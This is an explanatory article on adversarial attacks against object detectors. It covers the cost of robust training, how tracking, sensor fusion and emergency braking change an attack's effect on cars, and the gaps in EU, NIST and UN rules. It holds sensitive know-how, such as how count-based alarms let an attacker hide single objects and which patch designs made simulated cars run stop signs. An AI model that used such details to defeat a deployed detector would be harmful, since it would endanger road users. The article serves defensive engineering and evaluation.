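Anyone who deploys a detector that others may want to defeat has to decide how much accuracy on clean images to give up for accuracy under attack. On COCO, Li and colleagues' ordinary Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 62.2 on clean images and 0.1 under a white-box attack at 4/255. Their adversarially trained version scores 49.3 on clean images and 25.5 under the same attack. Which version is better depends on how often someone attacks and how much harm a failure would do.

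### How common must attacks be for robust training to pay?

Let $p$ be the share of images that an attacker perturbs, and treat AP50 as if it were an average over images. The robust detector loses 12.9 points on every clean image and gains 25.4 on every attacked one, so it comes out ahead when

$$p > \frac{12.9}{12.9 + 25.4} \approx 0.34$$

Failures under attack usually cost more than ordinary ones, because the attacker picks the moment. If a lost point on an attacked image costs $k$ times as much as one on a clean image, the break-even share is

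$$p^* = \frac{12.9}{12.9 + 25.4\,k}$$

| Cost ratio $k$ | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

With equal costs, the break-even share is similar for the other two detectors that Li and colleagues trained on COCO, at 38% for FCOS and 32% for DN-DETR.

These figures are approximate because AP isn't an average over images. An attack that only deletes boxes fits the formula fairly well, since recall falls in proportion to the number of attacked images. An attack that adds confident false boxes lowers AP by more than the formula gives, because it reduces precision for the whole set, including the clean images.

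The calculation also assumes that the attacker has the detector's weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on other models often removed only about a tenth of a detector's accuracy. An ordinary Faster R-CNN that lost a tenth would still score about 56, which is more than the robust version scores on clean images. Against such a weak attacker, the ordinary detector would therefore be more accurate even if every image were perturbed. Those tests probably underestimated how well attacks transfer, so this is the most favourable case for the ordinary detector.

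An operator can't estimate $p$ from past records, as they could estimate how often rain blurs a lens, because attackers choose when to act. Suppose a camera at a gate takes 10,000 pictures a day, and a smuggler's van appears in 50 of them. An attacker who perturbs only those 50 raises $p$ to 0.5% for that day and hides the van, even if the previous year's records show no attacks. Someone who breaks into a server that handles many cameras could raise $p$ from zero to one overnight. The operator's own choices also affect $p$, since a detector known to be fragile is a more attractive target.

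Operators can better judge the risk by asking which images an attacker could reach and what they would gain by changing them. If a failure under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the operator can't rule out that one image in 200 is attacked, the robust detector is the better choice. But it still loses almost half of its AP50 under attack, so the operator also has to consider how the rest of the system handles detection errors.

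### From a missed box to a missed stop

Before braking, a self-driving car combines detections across video frames, compares them with data from other sensors, predicts how objects will move and plans its own motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and mapped how errors pass from one stage to the next. They conclude that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm. To cause a collision, an error typically has to last over enough frames, outweigh the other sensors' data and involve something close to the vehicle. They built the maps by hand from expert judgement, so the maps list conditions for harm but not probabilities.

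Tracking is the first obstacle for an attacker. A tracker typically accepts an object after detecting it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it only after missing it in $R$ consecutive frames. If an attack hides the object in each frame with probability $q$, independently of the others, it hides the object throughout a given run of $R$ frames with probability $q^R$. For $q = 0.7$, this is 12% when $R$ is 6 and less than one in a million when $R$ is 40. For $q = 0.98$, it is 89% and 45% for the same values of $R$. Real misses come in clusters, so these numbers understate the risk, but an attack that succeeds on most single frames may still achieve little against a tracker.

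Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at detection needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which they considered out of reach for the attacks of the time. A white-box attacker who can perturb every frame digitally may well reach that rate, because undefended detectors keep so little accuracy under attack.

Tracking can also help the attacker, because the tracker carries an error forward after the detector has recovered. An attack that Jia and colleagues designed for the tracker succeeded almost every time with an average of three attacked frames, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

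Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give the clearest measurement of the gap between an attack's effect on a detector and its effect on the vehicle, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed stop signs with patches from earlier research, filmed them from a roadside approach at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found the signs. They then simulated a car that missed stop signs at the same rates, using a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

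The car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, although one patch had a success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2. The patches worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71.2% was also a poor measure of the attack. It is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign, averaged over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for an unaltered sign was 66.4%, so the patch added only about 5 points.

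The car is still vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches to work at the distances that matter for braking, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. The average success rate against the detectors rose much less, by about a third. Even without the redesign, an adversarial T-shirt from earlier work led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of simulated runs.

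*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial products. Some succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested. One likely reason is that many products store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a system has to prevent the sign from being recognised at any point during the approach. The same memory could make a fake sign more persistent, since a brief recognition might be enough for the system to store it.

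### When does a second sensor help?

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, it fails to brake for only 1 in 10,000. If an attacker stops the camera from detecting pedestrians, this rises to 1 in 100. If the car instead brakes only when both sensors agree, the same attack prevents braking every time. The second rule protects better against attacks that make a sensor report an object that isn't there, so no single rule is best against both kinds of attack.

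Many systems combine the sensors with a neural network, which makes the rule for combining them harder to see. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compared detectors that used a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) or both. Using both improved clean accuracy. A model that merged the two inputs at an early stage was also much more robust than the camera-only model when the attack perturbed the whole image, which is the setting closest to a small perturbation of every pixel.

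Adding LiDAR offers less protection when the network relies heavily on the camera. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR models with patches that altered the camera image but not the LiDAR data, and all six became less accurate. On average, a patch on an object cut its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. For two of the models, a patch on the road or another part of the background could hide nearby objects, and mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

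*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in five camera-radar models. Disturbing the camera badly damaged both object detection and distance estimates, while disturbing the radar had smaller effects. The camera disturbances were blur and lens distortion, which require no knowledge of the model. An attacker who computes perturbations should be able to do at least as much damage.

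A separate safety system can be more independent than a second input to the same network. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this with OpenPilot in simulation in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). They altered the perception system's output directly instead of rendering patches, using errors of sizes that earlier patch attacks had achieved, such as overstating the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs without an attack. The table shows the percentage of accidents that each combination of safeguards prevented. The command check blocks acceleration and braking beyond set limits.

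| Safeguards | Wrong distance | Wrong steering curve | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command check | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Emergency braking, same data as the attacked system | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking, independent data | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver, command check and independent emergency braking | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

Emergency braking with its own data prevented every accident caused by wrong distances, but braking that shared the attacked data prevented fewer than a fifth. Two safeguards that depend on the same camera can therefore fail together, even if different teams built them. Independent braking was much less effective against steering errors, because it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane.

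Adding safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the full set of safeguards prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. Their figures suggest that the command check is at least partly responsible, since the driver and the check together prevented only 38.3%, and adding the emergency brake improved that result. The check may have blocked some of the driver's own hard braking. An operator can't assume that adding a safeguard makes the system safer, and has to test safeguards in combination.

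*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests the attack closest to a small l-infinity perturbation. Changing the camera image by less than 4 brightness levels led to hazards in 82.6% of simulated runs when emergency braking was off or shared the attacked camera, and in 48.7% when emergency braking had its own camera. Independence reduced the harm in both studies, but nearly eliminated it only in Chen and colleagues' simpler setting.

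### Alarms and human review

Monitoring for a sudden drop in the number of detections catches a crude attack that removes them all, but it fails if wrong boxes remain, as they did with EMS-YOLO. Kang and Baek point out that common monitoring tools rely on such a drop.

The alarm has a more basic weakness when an attacker wants to hide only one object. Suppose a street camera detects 20 objects on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. An alarm set at three standard deviations below the average goes off when the count falls below 7, so an attacker can typically hide one pedestrian, or even a dozen, without triggering it. A more sensitive alarm would give false alarms on quiet mornings. Comparing the camera's detections with radar detections is a better check because it can reveal which object is missing.

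Human reviewers aren't fooled by changes of a few brightness levels, but they won't see a photograph hidden by a vanishing attack if the service sends them only what the detector flags. The service therefore also needs to show them a random sample of unflagged images. Checking 1% of these can expose a campaign, since it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 attacked uploads. It does little against someone who needs to succeed only once, because it has only a 1% chance of catching a single attacked upload.

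### What each protection removes

The measures open to an operator address different parts of an attack.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the path from camera to detector | Changes to pixels after capture | Printed objects, stickers on the lens, images that the attacker supplies |
| Keeping the weights private | Attacks computed directly on the deployed model | Transferred attacks, queries and leaks |
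| Robust training | Part of the damage from perturbations within the training budget | The rest of that damage, larger budgets and some other kinds of attack |
| Independent sensors | Failures that occur when only the camera is wrong | Failures of shared data, and wrong decisions when sensors disagree |
| Limits on acting on one detection | Harm from brief errors | Harm from errors that last, and from objects the system never detects |

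If the operator owns the camera, the first step is to protect the path images take from the camera to the detector. An attacker who can't alter the pixels after capture can't apply an exact l-infinity perturbation, however fragile the detector is. Encryption, authentication of each frame and signed software updates are ordinary security measures that don't reduce detection accuracy.

Small bounded perturbations matter most when images cross a network. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small robot car that sent its camera images to a server running YOLOv8. A white-box attack on the server lowered precision from 0.73 to 0.22 and recall from 0.68 to 0.15. They describe the budget as 8/255, but the value they give, 0.04, is closer to 10/255.

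In their driving trials, they delayed or dropped network traffic but did not alter the images. A 150-millisecond delay was enough to make the car run all three stop signs on its track. Authentication would stop someone from altering the images but not from delaying traffic, so the car also needs a safe response to late data.

Keeping the weights private also takes little effort, but an operator can't tell whether they have leaked. Secrecy also conflicts with robust training, because the best recipe starts from a public backbone. In Li and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on another detector with the same backbone often did about 70% to 90% as much damage as a white-box attack. An operator who follows the recipe therefore gives outsiders a good substitute model for computing attacks. The recipe is still worth following if an attacker might obtain the weights anyway, because the robust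 detector keeps far more accuracy in the worst case. Training a private backbone would avoid the conflict but cost much more.

Limiting how a system acts on detections works best against attacks that make the detector report an object that isn't there. A security system can require several seconds of consistent detections before it locks a door, and a weapon can require a person's confirmation before it fires. Attacks that hide a real object are harder to handle, because there is no detection to check. The system then needs a cautious default. A car, for example, could stay slow enough to stop in time using radar alone, regardless of whether the camera detects anything ahead. This makes the car slower even when there is no attack.

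The order in which to add defenses depends on who controls the images. For a car or a guarded camera, the operator should secure the feed and add an independent sensor before turning to robust training, which lowers clean AP50 by 13 points. A service that scans uploaded photographs can't secure a feed or add a sensor, so its main options are keeping the weights private, robust training and random human review.

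### What do the rules require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not define a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum accuracy under attack. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks.

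These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many of the detectors studied in research fall outside Article 15. The Act largely leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own sectors' legislation, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A detector that counts boxes in a warehouse would usually not be high-risk.

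The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and uses the term "evasion attacks" for perturbations of a trained model's input. It also discusses defences, including adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, and their drawbacks. The document is voluntary guidance on terms and methods, and does not set a pass-or-fail test for detectors.

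UN Regulations No. 152 and No. 155 for vehicles prescribe no tests with adversarial images. No. 152, on emergency braking, sets the highest speed at which a car may still hit a test target. No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess risks and test their security measures sufficiently, but lets them choose the tests.

Aviation and defence rules are similarly general. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model remains stable and robust, but it doesn't set an l-infinity budget. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Such testing resembles an adaptive attack, but the directive doesn't set a numerical requirement for detectors.

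None of these texts sets a minimum mAP under attack for a buyer to accept. Until one does, the buyer has to specify the test in the contract. The contract could require a report of the lowest AP50 across several white-box attacks at 4/255 and 8/255 on the buyer's own images, with a separate figure for small objects. For a vehicle, it should also require closed-loop trials in which the tester perturbs the camera feed and counts collisions and missed stops, first with all safeguards running and then with each one switched off in turn.
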